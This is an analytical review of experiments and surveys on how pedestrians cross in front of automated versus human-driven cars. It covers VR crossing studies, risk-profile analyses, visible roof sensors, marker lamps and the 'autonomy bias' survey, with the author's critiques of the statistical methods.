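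The AVs in the experiment looked and braked differently from the HDVs. Participants learned beforehand to recognise AVs by the empty driver's seat and a box-shaped lidar on the roof, so the result can't separate the effect of the car's appearance from the effect of believing it was automated. HDVs always braked at a constant rate, while some AVs braked in two or three stages. Kalatian and Farooq also discarded every crossing with a PET under 1.5 s because they wanted to study only safe crossings. These were the boldest crossings, and if people made more of them in front of AVs, discarding them would make pedestrians look more hesitant near AVs than they were.

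In a later, larger experiment, Farooq, Nazemi and colleagues (*Spatial Differences in Pedestrian-AV Interactions in Future Urban Environments*, 2024) put 171 people on a virtual street in Toronto and 257 on one in Newcastle, England. Neither street had a marked crossing. The vehicles were ordinary cars, AVs with a roof sign, or AVs with an external display that showed pedestrians a red signal to stop or a green signal to go. Participants had 60 s to find "a safe and suitable moment to cross".

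Crossing in time was sometimes hard because the average gap in the Toronto traffic was only 3.0 to 3.2 s, about the shortest that pedestrians normally accept. Participants failed to cross in time in 10% of the Toronto sessions and 3% of the Newcastle sessions.

Farooq and colleagues analysed the waits with hazard ratios, which compare the chance that someone still waiting sets off at any given moment. The ratio for AVs with a roof sign was 0.92, so people were 8% less likely to set off than in front of ordinary cars. If the chance of setting off were constant over time, an average wait of 10 s would become 10.9 s. The ratio for AVs with a display was 0.97, which was not significantly different from 1. Other factors had much larger effects. A traffic island in the middle of the street gave a ratio of 1.44, and a simulated pedestrian who ran across gave 1.28.

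### Sorting crossings into risk profiles

Average waiting time is a poor guide to close calls, which are rare but matter most for safety. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) therefore uses data from the Toronto and Newcastle programme to examine how close each session came to a collision. The data covered 109 participants in Toronto and 249 in Newcastle, each with 12 to 24 sessions.

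They reduced each session to its most dangerous moment, using two alternative sets of indicators:

- The collision-course set uses the lowest TTC in the session, in a version that allows for braking and acceleration. It has a value only while the pedestrian and the car are heading for a collision.
- The arrival-time set uses the time until the later of the two reaches the point where their paths cross. It therefore covers near misses as well.

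Both sets also include the closing time at that moment, which is the distance between pedestrian and car divided by how fast that distance is shrinking.

In the earlier example, the pedestrian steps out at once and clears the lane with a PET of 0.5 s. The collision-course set has no values for this crossing. The arrival time is 3.0 s when she steps out and falls to 0.5 s as she leaves the lane.

Al-Haideri and colleagues then used latent profile analysis to group the sessions by time margin and closing time. This method assumes that the sessions come from several bell-shaped clusters, and estimates the centre, spread and share of sessions for each. It then calculates the probability that a session belongs to each cluster and assigns the session to the most probable one. The researchers chose the number of clusters using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters, and rejected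 any solution in which a cluster held fewer than 5% of the sessions.

Al-Haideri and colleagues found four to six clusters, depending on the city and the indicator set. They call these risk profiles and rank them by how short the arrival and closing times are. In the arrival-time set for Newcastle, the riskiest profile had a typical arrival time of about 2 s and a closing time of about 1 s, while the safest had about 15 s and 60 s. They give the profiles names such as "risk taker" and "negotiator", but these are guesses about people's attitudes based only on the numbers.

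| City | Indicator set | Sessions (AV / HDV) | In the riskiest profile (AV / HDV) | In the two riskiest profiles (AV / HDV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | Collision course | 445 / 242 | 15.1% / 19.0% | 44.9% / 31.8% |
| Newcastle | Arrival time | 1,141 / 569 | 31.3% / 23.2% | 42.9% / 28.3% |
| Toronto | Collision course | 607 / 584 | 20.8% / 20.4% | 28.8% / 26.4% |
| Toronto | Arrival time | 445 / 458 | 6.5% / 4.6% | 23.1% / 21.8% |

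In Newcastle, under the arrival-time set, the share of sessions in the riskiest profile was 8.1 percentage points higher for AVs than for HDVs (95% interval 1.8 to 14.1). Under the collision-course set, the share was lower for AVs, but the difference was not clear. Under both sets, a larger share of AV sessions than HDV sessions fell into the two riskiest profiles combined. Toronto showed no clear difference, although the intervals for the combined profiles include differences of 9 or 10 percentage points.

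The combined figure for the collision-course set in Newcastle is less dramatic than it looks. All of the excess comes from the second-riskiest profile, which accounted for 29.9% of AV sessions and 12.8% of HDV sessions. The three riskiest profiles in that set are close together, with times of about 3 s or slightly more, so a small change in timing can move a session from the third to the second.

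The published intervals treat the sessions as independent, as if 1,710 people had each crossed once. They match the result of calculating a separate interval for each percentage from the session counts and subtracting the opposite ends. But at most 249 people produced those sessions, about seven each, and the programme had people do each scenario twice.

How much this matters depends on how people differ. If some people are bolder than others around both kinds of car, the effect mostly cancels out. If people differ in how they react to AVs, it doesn't, and the true interval is wider than the calculation assumes. However, subtracting opposite ends of the two percentages' intervals is a cautious method. The usual formula for a difference between two percentages would give 3.7 to 12.5 points instead of 1.8 to 14.1. The Newcastle interval therefore leaves some room for extra uncertainty, but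 it would take an analysis that models each person's repeated sessions to tell whether there is enough.

The analysis includes a session only if both of its indicators have a value. The 249 people in Newcastle did at least 2,988 sessions, so the arrival-time set covers at most 57% of sessions and the collision-course set at most 23%. Inclusion depends on how the pedestrian and the car moved, so the remaining AV and HDV sessions may not be comparable, even though the researchers drew the scenarios at random.

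If a pedestrian hesitates and steps out late in front of a car that is already braking, the two may be on course to miss each other, in which case the collision-course set excludes that moment. Some encounters with an AV that brakes early would therefore be left out of the data. The arrival-time set should cover more sessions than the collision-course set, as it does in Newcastle, but in Toronto it covers fewer (903 against 1,191), and Al-Haideri and colleagues don't explain why.

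Al-Haideri and colleagues varied whether the AV had an external display, but they pool all AV sessions when comparing them with HDV sessions and leave the display's effect to future work. A green "go" signal invites people to step out while the car is still approaching, which shortens the arrival time, so some of the extra risk in Newcastle could come from people obeying the display. The share of AV sessions with a display may also differ between the cities, since AV sessions outnumber HDV sessions by about two to one in Newcastle and are about equal in Toronto.

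Even if the Newcastle difference is real, it doesn't show whether pedestrians were bolder or more cautious. Al-Haideri and colleagues suggest that people misread the AVs or felt unsure about them. Uncertain pedestrians would normally wait for a longer gap, but they might also hesitate and leave themselves less time, like the slow starters in Leeds. Such hesitation would fit the slightly longer waits that Farooq and colleagues found. People who trusted the AVs to stop would also leave short margins. The researchers acknowledge that the AVs may have approached or yielded differently, so the cars' motion could have produced the difference.

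### Being told that the car will stop

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, tested Millard-Ball's argument by giving participants the belief it depends on. At the University of Oldenburg in Germany, 36 people played a game in which they delivered pizza across a street with traffic moving at 50 km/h. A wave of cars passed, then a gap of about 3 s opened before a second wave, led by either an AV or an HDV. Players could push in front of the second wave or wait for it to pass.

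The researchers told players that AVs would always yield, and in the game they always did, while human drivers might or might not. A quick delivery earned an extra point in some rounds, and the researchers falsely said that a fatal collision would end the game and the player would lose the bonus. This threat attached at least some penalty to collisions, which most virtual-reality experiments don't do.

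With other conditions held equal, players pushed in front of AVs in 73% of trials and in front of HDVs in 26%, by far the largest difference in any of these experiments. But players could ask a human driver to stop by making a gesture and pressing a button, which worked half the time. When Şahin and colleagues left out the trials in which players had walked in front of an HDV without asking, the figures were 71% for AVs and 72% for HDVs. They conclude that people respond to the risk of a collision, not to automation itself.

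I would expect this to be right, but the second comparison is weaker evidence for it than the near-equal figures suggest.

Şahin and colleagues selected trials partly by what the players did, and in many of the remaining crossings in front of human-driven vehicles, the driver had already agreed to stop. The study therefore mostly compares an automated car that always yields with a human driver who has just yielded.

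The experiment shows how people behave when they are sure that AVs yield, but not how many people on a street believe this. A police officer who might catch the player lowered the share of crossings by 20 percentage points, so even pedestrians who trust AVs completely may hold back if they fear being caught. Another pedestrian who walked out and stopped the traffic raised the share by 33 points.

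### Faster roads and trucks

*An empirical investigation of Pedestrians’ crossing behaviors and trust* (KC, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) studied high-speed arterials, which are main roads with traffic at 40 mph (64 km/h) or more. In total, 56 adults made 336 virtual crossings. People waited less at the kerb and on the median, crossed faster and had fewer collisions with automated vehicles than with human-driven ones. They also had longer post-encroachment times, meaning more time passed between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it.

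Pedestrians who hurry can have both shorter waits, which suggest boldness, and longer PETs, which suggest caution. In the example of the car 30 m away, speeding up to 2 m/s would raise the pedestrian's PET from 0.5 s to 1.25 s. All four results would also occur if the AVs braked earlier than the simulated human drivers, even if people's beliefs did not change. Participants had more confidence in HDVs but rated AVs as more predictable, dependable and reliable.

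In *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), 603 people in China watched a virtual-reality video of nine automated trucks passing in a line at 20 km/h. The gaps between the trucks grew from 2 s to 9 s, and participants pressed a button at the last moment when they felt safe to cross. On average they accepted a gap of 5.35 s, and about 10% accepted 3 s or less. People who perceived more risk waited for longer gaps, and people who trusted automated trucks perceived less risk.

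Every truck was automated, so the experiment can't show whether people would treat human-driven trucks differently. Participants also pressed a button, which is closer to answering an online questionnaire than to crossing a road. In *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023), people who didn't physically cross had a significantly shorter critical gap and felt less stress. The 5.35 s gap may therefore be shorter than the same people would want on a real street.

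Greater trust also doesn't always make pedestrians more willing to cross. Ye and colleagues describe another Delft experiment, with 55 people, in which those who recognised a car as automated reported more trust but were less willing to cross in front of it.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | Road and speed | How AVs differed from HDVs | Result with AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
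| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues | One-way street, 30 km/h | Empty driver's seat, same motion | No clear difference |
| Kalatian and Farooq | City street, limits of 30 to 50 km/h | Empty seat, roof lidar, some staged braking | Longer waits |
| Farooq and colleagues | Two-lane street, 20 or 40 km/h | Roof sign or external display | Slightly longer waits with the sign, no clear difference with the display |
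| Al-Haideri and colleagues, Newcastle | Same programme | AVs with and without a display, pooled | More sessions with short time margins |
| Al-Haideri and colleagues, Toronto | Same programme | AVs with and without a display, pooled | No clear difference |
| KC and colleagues | High-speed arterial | AV or HDV | Shorter waits, longer PETs, fewer collisions |
| Şahin and colleagues | One-way traffic, 50 km/h | Players knew that AVs always yield | Far more crossings |

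Speed might explain some of this. To stop within a 3 s gap, a car must brake at 2.3 m/s² from 50 km/h and at 3.0 m/s² from 40 mph. A pedestrian who doubts that human drivers will brake that hard gains more from a dependable AV on a fast road, which would fit the shorter waits on arterials. But people waited longer on Kalatian and Farooq's streets, which had limits of up to 50 km/h, while Şahin and colleagues' players crossed far more often at the same speed. The Toronto and Newcastle programme varied the traffic speed, so it could test the idea directly, but neither published comparison of AVs and HDVs separates the results by speed.

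Road type doesn't explain why the results differ either. People waited longer for AVs than for HDVs both at the marked crossing in Kalatian and Farooq's experiment and at the unmarked crossings in Farooq and colleagues' experiment. A median, which lets people cross one lane at a time, shortened waits considerably, but that doesn't show whether it changes the difference between AVs and HDVs.

Comparing Newcastle and Toronto gives the best test of culture's effect, since the task was nearly the same in both cities. But the participants wore different headsets, only Toronto had snow, and the share of AV sessions differed. Al-Haideri and colleagues also rescaled the indicators and defined the profiles separately for each city, so the riskiest profile in Newcastle isn't the same as the riskiest one in Toronto. The difference between the cities' results may reflect local habits, but it could equally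 come from the method.

The instructions given to participants best explain the largest difference. Şahin and colleagues told players that AVs always stop and that human drivers don't always do so, and the players acted on this. Şahin and colleagues suggest that this is why their results differ from Kalatian and Farooq's. In Kalatian and Farooq's simulation, both kinds of vehicle braked for anyone who stepped out, so participants who learned from experience had no reason to favour the AVs. In Leeds, the empty car and the occupied one yielded equally often, and people crossed in front of them equally often.

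## Whether visible lidar and cameras change what pedestrians do

Unlike the players in the Oldenburg study, pedestrians on the street get no briefing, so they have to work out for themselves whether an approaching car is automated. On many AVs, the most obvious clue is the equipment on the roof.

### From the roof to the kerb

Visible sensors can affect a pedestrian's crossing only if she sees them before she decides and takes them as a sign that a computer is driving. She must also believe something about AVs that she doesn't believe about human drivers, for instance that they always stop. Then she has to act on that belief, even though the car's speed and distance already give her most of the information she needs.

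Even a strong reaction to visible sensors shrinks when averaged over all pedestrians, because only some of them will react. As an invented example, suppose that half of pedestrians notice the sensors in time, 60% of those take the car for an AV, and half of those hold a belief that would change their crossing. Then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% of pedestrians could react. If each of them wanted a gap one second longer, the average critical gap would rise by only 0.15 s.

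Detecting an average difference of 0.15 s would take a large experiment. The Delft results suggest that the difference between one person's gaps in front of two versions of a car has a standard deviation of about 1.5 s. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the standard formula gives (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.15)² = 784 people, and the Delft experiment had 24. The average may also stay the same if some pedestrians grow bolder and others more cautious. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that sensors don't matter, so it helps to look at the links one at a time.

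The road experiments covered so far bear on some of the links, but none of them varied the sensors on their own.

| Link | What road experiments found |
|---|---|
| Seeing the sensors in time | Most people interviewed at Stanford noticed the missing driver, but interviews afterwards can't show from how far away, or whether they saw the roof equipment first |
| Taking them as a sign of automation | Most people interviewed at Stanford thought the car was driving itself, but it had stickers and an empty seat as well as roof sensors |
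| Holding a belief about AVs | Only what people told interviewers afterwards |
| Acting on the belief | "Self-driving" panels made no significant difference to the critical gap in Delft, on a closed road that nobody crossed |

The evidence on sensors alone comes from videos and headsets.

### Seeing the sensors

Most people could easily see a roof-mounted lidar from the kerb. A unit 30 cm across spans a little over half a degree at 30 m, slightly wider than the full moon appears, and reflections don't hide it as they hide a driver. It is less certain that people look at the roof.

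In *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of young adults at Anhui Polytechnic University in China, 60 of whom completed the experiment. Participants watched videos of a car approaching from the left on a two-lane road and pressed a key when they would start to cross. The eye tracker recorded a look at the roof in 8.12% of trials, compared with more than 80% each for the grille, bonnet and windscreen.

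Only two of the five versions of the car had anything on the roof. Even if every look at the roof came in trials with those two versions, people looked at it in only about 20% of those trials. This fits other eye-tracking studies that Lyu and colleagues cite, in which people's gaze moves from the road surface to the grille, the bonnet and then the windscreen.

However, people can notice a large object without looking straight at it. The videos also showed a 150-degree view on a desktop monitor. The car was 39 m away when the tracker began counting looks, and a sensor unit half a metre wide would then have been about a millimetre wide on the screen if the car was near the middle of the picture. On a street it would look about eight times as large, so the 8% figure probably understates how often pedestrians would look at the roof of a real car.

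None of these experiments measured the distance at which people recognise roof sensors. The most comparable figure comes from Leeds, where participants could tell from an average of 34 m whether anyone was sitting in a virtual car without windows.

### Recognising an AV

Many people fail to recognise an AV even when it looks nothing like an ordinary car. Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019), in *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, filmed a box-shaped automated shuttle and an ordinary Volvo on a road at Delft University of Technology. Using a smartphone headset, 55 people watched 32 short clips and said after each one whether they would cross. The shuttle appeared in 24 of the clips.

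The advertisement for the study did not mention AVs. All but two participants said they knew in general what an automated vehicle was, but only 32 of the 55 (58%) knew that the shuttle was one. Most participants came from the university, so some of the 32 may have heard about the shuttle there rather than recognised it by its appearance. People who see a fleet of AVs pass every day would probably recognise one much more often, and people who see an ordinary saloon with a box on its roof might do so less often.

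Roof sensors are also an unreliable sign that a car is driving itself. Recording vehicles, such as the lidar-topped cars used to collect the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, look the same whether a person or a computer is driving. Some AVs, meanwhile, have no visible sensors. Lyu and colleagues show pictures of Chinese prototypes licensed for road testing, some with lettering and roof equipment and others that could pass for ordinary cars.

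*The Impact of Vehicle Appearance and Vehicle Behavior on Pedestrian Interaction* (Dey, Martens and colleagues, 2017) reports that Volvo made its first test AVs inconspicuous out of concern that other road users would bully them. Volvo was designing against the behavior Millard-Ball predicted. Google instead gave its car a cute appearance so that people would regard it as harmless and slow.

### What people believe about the car

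Pedestrians who recognise an AV differ in what they believe about it. In Lyu and colleagues' questionnaire, 45% agreed that they would feel safe crossing in front of an AV, 38% were neutral and 17% disagreed. If a sensor unit convinced all of them that a car was automated, it could make some bolder and others more cautious.

In the Delft videos, the 32 people who recognised the shuttle trusted AVs more than the other participants did (an average of 5.1 against 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7). But they were less willing to cross, saying yes in 51.9% of trials compared with 58.7%. After adjusting for trust, speed, gap and the other factors, their odds of crossing were about half those of the other participants (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.98). Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that these people may have known the limitations of current AVs and taken more care.

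This is weaker evidence of caution around AVs than it seems. The two percentages cover all of each person's trials, including the quarter that showed the Volvo. The researchers also found no significant interactions between the factors, so there is no evidence that people who recognised the shuttle held back from it in particular. They may simply have been more careful pedestrians. The same doubt applies to the slow starters in the Leeds headset experiment.

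Trust doesn't reliably predict crossing either. Ye and colleagues cite a Chinese survey of 589 people in which those who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross, but in Leeds trust was not significantly associated with the decision to cross.

### The same car with and without sensors

The cleanest way to test the effect of visible sensors is to add them to a car and change nothing else. Ackermans, Dey and colleagues (2020) did this in virtual reality in *The effects of explicit intention communication, conspicuous sensors, and pedestrian attitude*. They suspected that an extensive sensor system would make people hesitate, because people might mistrust automation. They varied whether the car had conspicuous sensors and whether it had an external display, and measured how willing participants were to cross. They also looked at each participant's attitude towards AVs.

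The sensors made no difference across the whole sample, but they led to more efficient crossing decisions among people with a more negative attitude towards AVs. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes this result as a greater willingness to cross. It counts against the suspicion that visible sensors make pedestrians less willing to cross by provoking mistrust, since the people most likely to mistrust the car showed the opposite effect.

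One possible explanation is that pedestrians may take visible sensors as a sign that the car can detect people, as well as a sign that it is automated. That would reassure someone who doubts that AVs detect people, while someone who already trusts AVs has less reason to change her mind. This is only a guess, though, and the result comes from a subgroup. A pattern that appears in one part of a sample but not in the whole is more likely to be a fluke than an overall effect would be.

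In *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, Colley, Hummler and Rukzio added Ackermans's sensor model to a virtual Volkswagen Passat. They showed 59 people in the United States twelve online videos of an approaching car whose passenger made a gesture that could be read as "stop". The car was a plain Passat, the Passat with the sensors, or a futuristic car modelled on a Mercedes concept. The car's external display showed the word "STOPPING" in every video.

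Participants said they would cross during the car's approach in 29.7% of cases with the plain Passat, 37.7% with the sensor-equipped Passat and 32.6% with the futuristic car. There were 236 answers for each car, four per person. If all the answers were independent, the 8-point difference between the two Passats would be compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 17 points. Colley and colleagues found no significant effect of appearance on willingness to cross, although they write in places that the sensors raised it. The estimate is in the direction of bolder crossing, like Ackermans and colleagues' subgroup result.

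The gaze experiment in Anhui adds a direct measure of timing. Lyu and colleagues built up their car in stages:

| Version of the car | Average time to the decision when the car yielded |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 8.61 s |
| No driver | 8.62 s |
| No driver, lettering | 8.61 s |
| No driver, lettering, roof sensor | 8.65 s |
| No driver, lettering, roof sensor, external display | 7.52 s |

The effect of the roof sensor is 0.05 s, the difference between the fourth row and the third. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.3 s. This interval is much narrower than Delft's and makes a delay of half a second unlikely in this situation.

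The situation was unusual, however. The car came into view 80 m away at 50 km/h. When it yielded, it started braking after 3 s and stopped after 8 s, 4 m from the pedestrian. Without the display, people pressed the key on average about 0.6 s after the car stopped, so the experiment mostly tested whether a sensor makes people hesitate in front of a stationary car. When the car didn't yield, 92% crossed after it had passed, when its equipment no longer mattered. The researchers also excluded 118 early crossings (4% of all trials), including the boldest decisions, from their tests because people had pressed the key before the car showed whether it would yield.

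By the time the sensor appeared, the car already had an empty driver's seat and lettering that identified it as automated, so people learned little from the sensor. Colley and colleagues also told everyone that the vehicle was highly automated. Neither experiment can therefore show what happens when sensors are the only clue, as on an AV with an attentive safety driver. To test that, researchers would need to show people an ordinary-looking car with someone in the driver's seat, with and without roof sensors, and not mention automation beforehand.

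Lyu and colleagues' data don't support their further conclusion that roof sensors use up pedestrians' visual attention. People looked more often at the two cars with lettering and no display than at the car with a driver, but the extra looks went to the bonnet, where the lettering was. They looked at the roof so rarely that the researchers left it out of the statistical tests. In the questionnaire, 47% of participants called the roof sensor important to their decisions and 68% said the same of the lettering, although neither affected when they crossed. Participants in Delft had similarly overstated the influence of the panels.

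### Looking automated, large or new

A lidar unit on the roof also makes a car taller and stranger-looking, and a purpose-built AV may differ from an ordinary car in size, shape and expression. People who hesitate may be reacting to any of these. Dey and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a car's looks from the effect of what people believe about who is driving.

For the 2017 pilot, more than 100 people rated photographs of ten cars for qualities such as friendliness, power and how futuristic they looked. The researchers picked a white Renault Twizy, a very small electric car, as the friendly and futuristic one, and a white BMW 3 Series saloon as the aggressive and ordinary one. They filmed each car driving at a constant 50 km/h and braking to a stop, then cut the videos off at various distances. Participants rated how willing they would be to cross at that moment.

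One group of participants saw a driver in a high-visibility jacket, and the other saw what looked like a driverless car, with the driver hidden in a seat costume like Stanford's. The outside of the cars was the same for both groups.

*Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation, external appearance* (Dey, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports the finished experiment, which had 60 participants and tested distances from 45 m down to 1.5 m. Knowing whether the car was automated or manually driven had no significant effect on willingness to cross at any distance. Whether the car was slowing down mattered most. At some distances where its movement did not make clear what it would do, people responded differently to the two cars and had less confidence in the futuristic one.

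This suggests that the Twizy's looks put people off for reasons other than automation. If people had hesitated because they thought it was an AV, presenting the BMW as an AV should also have made them hesitate, but it didn't. However, each driving mode was tested on a different group of about 30 people. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect of belief.

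Size is unlikely to explain the difference in confidence, because it should have favored the small car. In interviews with the pilot's first 44 participants, 57% of those who saw the manual cars and 70% of those who saw the automated ones said appearance had mattered, and they mostly meant size. They reasoned that they could get out of a small car's way more quickly. Most also said that nothing else about the car's looks had played a part. Yet people had less confidence in the small car, even though they had also rated it the friendlier of the two.

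That leaves novelty as the most likely explanation. People may be less confident judging the speed and braking of an unfamiliar vehicle. Comparing only two cars can't confirm this, because they differ in too many ways at once, and Dey and colleagues name size, aggressiveness and novelty as possible causes. The futuristic car in Colley and colleagues' videos made no significant difference to crossing, so a futuristic design doesn't always put people off.

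Some participants in the pilot found it easier to believe that the Twizy was automated because it looked "robotic", and the finished experiment is consistent with this. A new shape can therefore help people recognise an AV and also make them wary because it is new, so comparing an unusual AV with a familiar car mixes the two effects. Roof sensors pose a similar but smaller problem. Fitting a luggage box of the same size to an otherwise identical car would show whether people respond to the lidar or just to something bulky on the roof.

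### Lamps that mark an automated car

A lamp that lights up only while the computer is driving is less ambiguous than roof sensors, which stay visible when a person takes over. Colley and colleagues tested one, a turquoise light at the top of the windscreen. They chose turquoise because it is easy to see and has no established meaning in traffic.

With the lamp on, participants were more inclined to think the vehicle, not the person inside, was in control. They also trusted the vehicle slightly more, at 3.56 against 3.46 on a five-point scale. The lamp's effect on crossing is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. In the counts, people said they would cross during the approach in 30% of cases with the lamp and 37% without it. But in the statistical model, the odds of crossing were 2.2 times as high with the lamp, and the difference was not significant. Either the counts or the model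 results may be mislabelled.

Other tests of marker lamps have found little change in behaviour. According to Colley and colleagues, Faas, Stange and Baumann (2021) combined a status lamp with an attentive driver, a distracted driver and a tinted windscreen, and found no significant differences in when people started to cross. In Lau and colleagues' road experiment, the signal that showed only that the car was automated didn't make people cross earlier either. External displays that show the car's next move have had a much clearer effect. In Anhui, pedestrians decided more than a second earlier with the display that showed a pedestrian symbol when the car yielded.

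Pedestrians also have to learn what a marker lamp means. Colley and colleagues explained their lamp before every video. They cite earlier work in which people without an explanation took lights on a car for a warning or thought the car was an emergency vehicle. A pedestrian who mistakes a turquoise lamp for an emergency light may well wait for that reason rather than because the car is automated.

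## Surveys in which only the description of the car changes

Researchers can tell people that a car drives itself, instead of relying on them to notice an empty seat or a roof sensor and work out what it means. If researchers show everyone the same video but tell only half the viewers that the car is automated, both halves see the same speed, braking and looks. Any difference in the answers, apart from chance, then comes from what the viewers believe.

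Written scenarios don't give this control because readers have to picture the car for themselves. Changing one phrase may also change the speed and shape of the car they imagine. Someone who reads "driverless" may picture a slow, boxy shuttle, while someone who reads "human driver" may picture an ordinary saloon going at a fair speed.

### Eight clips and two labels

The most careful study of this kind, *Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024), used film of real encounters at marked crosswalks without traffic lights in Vancouver, British Columbia. From 3,176 encounters with a PET under 4 s, the researchers picked out 36 in which the car was a dark, recent saloon that could pass for an AV, then chose eight clips from these. Two clips had a PET of 3 to 4 s, three had 2 to 3 s and three had less than 2 s. The footage dates from 2018, and the researchers presume that people were driving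 all the cars.

In late 2021 they recruited residents of the province through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention AVs. After exclusions, the sample was 1,133 people who had each watched all eight clips. A caption described the car as a "self-driving vehicle" in four randomly chosen clips and as a "regular vehicle" in the other four. After each clip, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the pedestrian felt comfortable and that the risk of injury was low. They also rated whether the car had yielded and whether it should have.

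Nobody rated the same clip under both labels, so the researchers estimated the label's effect with a statistical model that allowed for how generously each person generally rated clips and how well each clip scored with everybody. A person's Autonomy Bias is the remaining difference in their ratings of clips labelled "self-driving", and it is negative if they rated AVs less favourably. The model also estimated how much each extra second of PET raised a rating, so the researchers could express the bias in seconds.

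| Rating, from −10 to 10 | Average change with the "self-driving" label | Rise for each extra second of PET | Bias in seconds of PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's comfort | −0.45 | 1.12 | −0.40 s |
| Adequate yielding | −0.35 | 1.40 | −0.25 s |
| Pedestrian's safety | −0.20 | 1.75 | −0.11 s |

A car labelled "self-driving" would have to leave 0.4 s more than the same car with a human driver, or 4 m more road at 10 m/s, for viewers to think the pedestrian equally comfortable. All three averages differ significantly from zero, and the 95% interval for comfort, calculated from the spread of the individual results, is about −0.6 to −0.2 s. The effect is small. In earlier work in the same city, the team found that cars have to leave 1.2 s more than bicycles for pedestrians to seem equally comfortable.

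At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked whether people had believed the labels. Of the 1,133 participants, 102 said they hadn't. But 60 of those had already reported differences between how the two kinds of car behaved, so the researchers suspected that they had been fooled and didn't want to admit it. They kept those 60 and dropped the other 42, leaving 1,091 people for the analysis. People saw differences in driving even though all the cars were human-driven and a computer had sorted them into the two groups at random.

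### How much people really differ

Gill and colleagues use the comfort rating to class 41% of the population as sceptics, with a bias of at least 1 s against AVs, and 34% as optimists, with a bias of at least 1 s in favour of AVs. The remaining 25% are in between. The researchers calculate that AVs would have to leave 3.7 s more than HDVs for 85% of people to find the two equally comfortable. In *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (2023), a report for Vancouver's transport authority, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues turned the 3.7 s into a recommendation for how AVs should drive.

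These figures are much less reliable than the averages. Each person's bias comes from comparing four clips with four others, so one odd rating can shift it a lot. The typical standard error of one person's comfort bias is 3.16 points, or 2.8 s. If everybody in the province had the same bias of −0.4 s, errors of that size alone would put about 42% of people in the sceptical group, 31% in the optimistic group and 27% in between, which is almost the published split.

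People seem to differ somewhat in their comfort bias. It was individually significant for 13.5% of participants, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The individual results also vary more than error alone would explain, with a standard deviation of 3.84 points. Removing the part due to error leaves a standard deviation between people of about 2 points, or a little under 2 s. On that rough estimate, the extra time that would satisfy 85% of people falls from 3.7 s to about 2.4 s.

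People who were enthusiastic about AVs or comfortable with new technology rated the "self-driving" clips more favourably. Men rated them less favourably than other participants did, although men were also more enthusiastic about AVs. Gill and colleagues suggest that men trusted the technology more and so judged its lapses more harshly. They found no significant effect of age, race or travel habits on the bias.

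Overall, people's stated feelings about AVs had a correlation of only 0.1 with their ratings of them. Errors in the individual scores pull that figure towards zero, so the true correlation is probably stronger, but it would still be weak even if it were twice as large.

### Rules for computers, risk for people

Participants could also write about the encounters, and 545 of them left 2,129 comments. In *Rules versus risk*, Bardutz, Bigazzi and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the comments into topics and test which topics came up more often under each label. When people thought the car was automated, they wrote more about whether it followed the rules, for example that it should come to a complete stop instead of rolling. When they thought a person was driving, they wrote more about how the people involved reduced the risk, as in the comment "Eye contact helps drivers anticipate."

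Participants also gave pedestrians more responsibility for being alert and careful around AVs. One viewer wondered whether a pedestrian who hadn't looked both ways had expected the car to stop because it was automated. Millard-Ball expects this belief to make people bold.

The comments suggest that the lower ratings may reflect disappointment more than fear. At the start of the survey, the researchers defined self-driving vehicles as ones that carry out all driving tasks, including "yielding at crosswalks". Participants then watched human drivers pass close to pedestrians, and half the time a caption said that a computer was responsible. They may have seen a rolling stop as ordinary for a person but as a fault in a machine that is supposed to yield. If so, the bias applies to AVs that drive like people, and might not apply to an AV that always stopped fully. The survey can't test this, since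 every clip showed human driving.

In the 2023 report, a large majority of participants wanted AVs to be clearly identifiable, with a person in the driver's seat. Identifying every AV would also lead more pedestrians to believe that a car is automated, and that belief slightly lowered these ratings.

### Asking people what they would do

Other researchers have asked people to predict their own crossing behavior. *Assessing Pedestrians' Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2019), funded by the US Department of Transportation, describes five online studies with 4,819 participants in total. Three of the studies, with 1,595 participants, compared an AV with an HDV. Only one of those three, with 791 participants, included Indians as well as Americans.

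Participants imagined walking up to a four-way junction without traffic lights. A car had stopped at the stop sign, and both they and the car needed to cross. Some participants read that the car had no human driver, and the others read that it had a licensed one. They then rated seven statements about their willingness to cross, from −2 to +2.

Americans were much less willing to cross in front of the driverless car, and American women were the least willing. Indians were more willing to cross in general, and whether the car was driverless made little difference to them. The other two studies recruited only Americans and found the same reluctance. Based on the published test results, the effect is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Dey and colleagues' video experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

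Winter and colleagues didn't test why the two countries differed. Everyone had only the same few sentences and a diagram to go on, so Americans and Indians may well have pictured different junctions and drivers.

In one of the American studies, 408 people rated how strongly they felt like each of six faces showing emotions such as fear and happiness. Fear accounted for part of the reluctance to cross in both men and women. But people reported their fear and their willingness to cross in the same sitting, after reading the same scenario, so the study can't show that the fear came first. People who had already decided not to cross may have reported more fear to match their decision.

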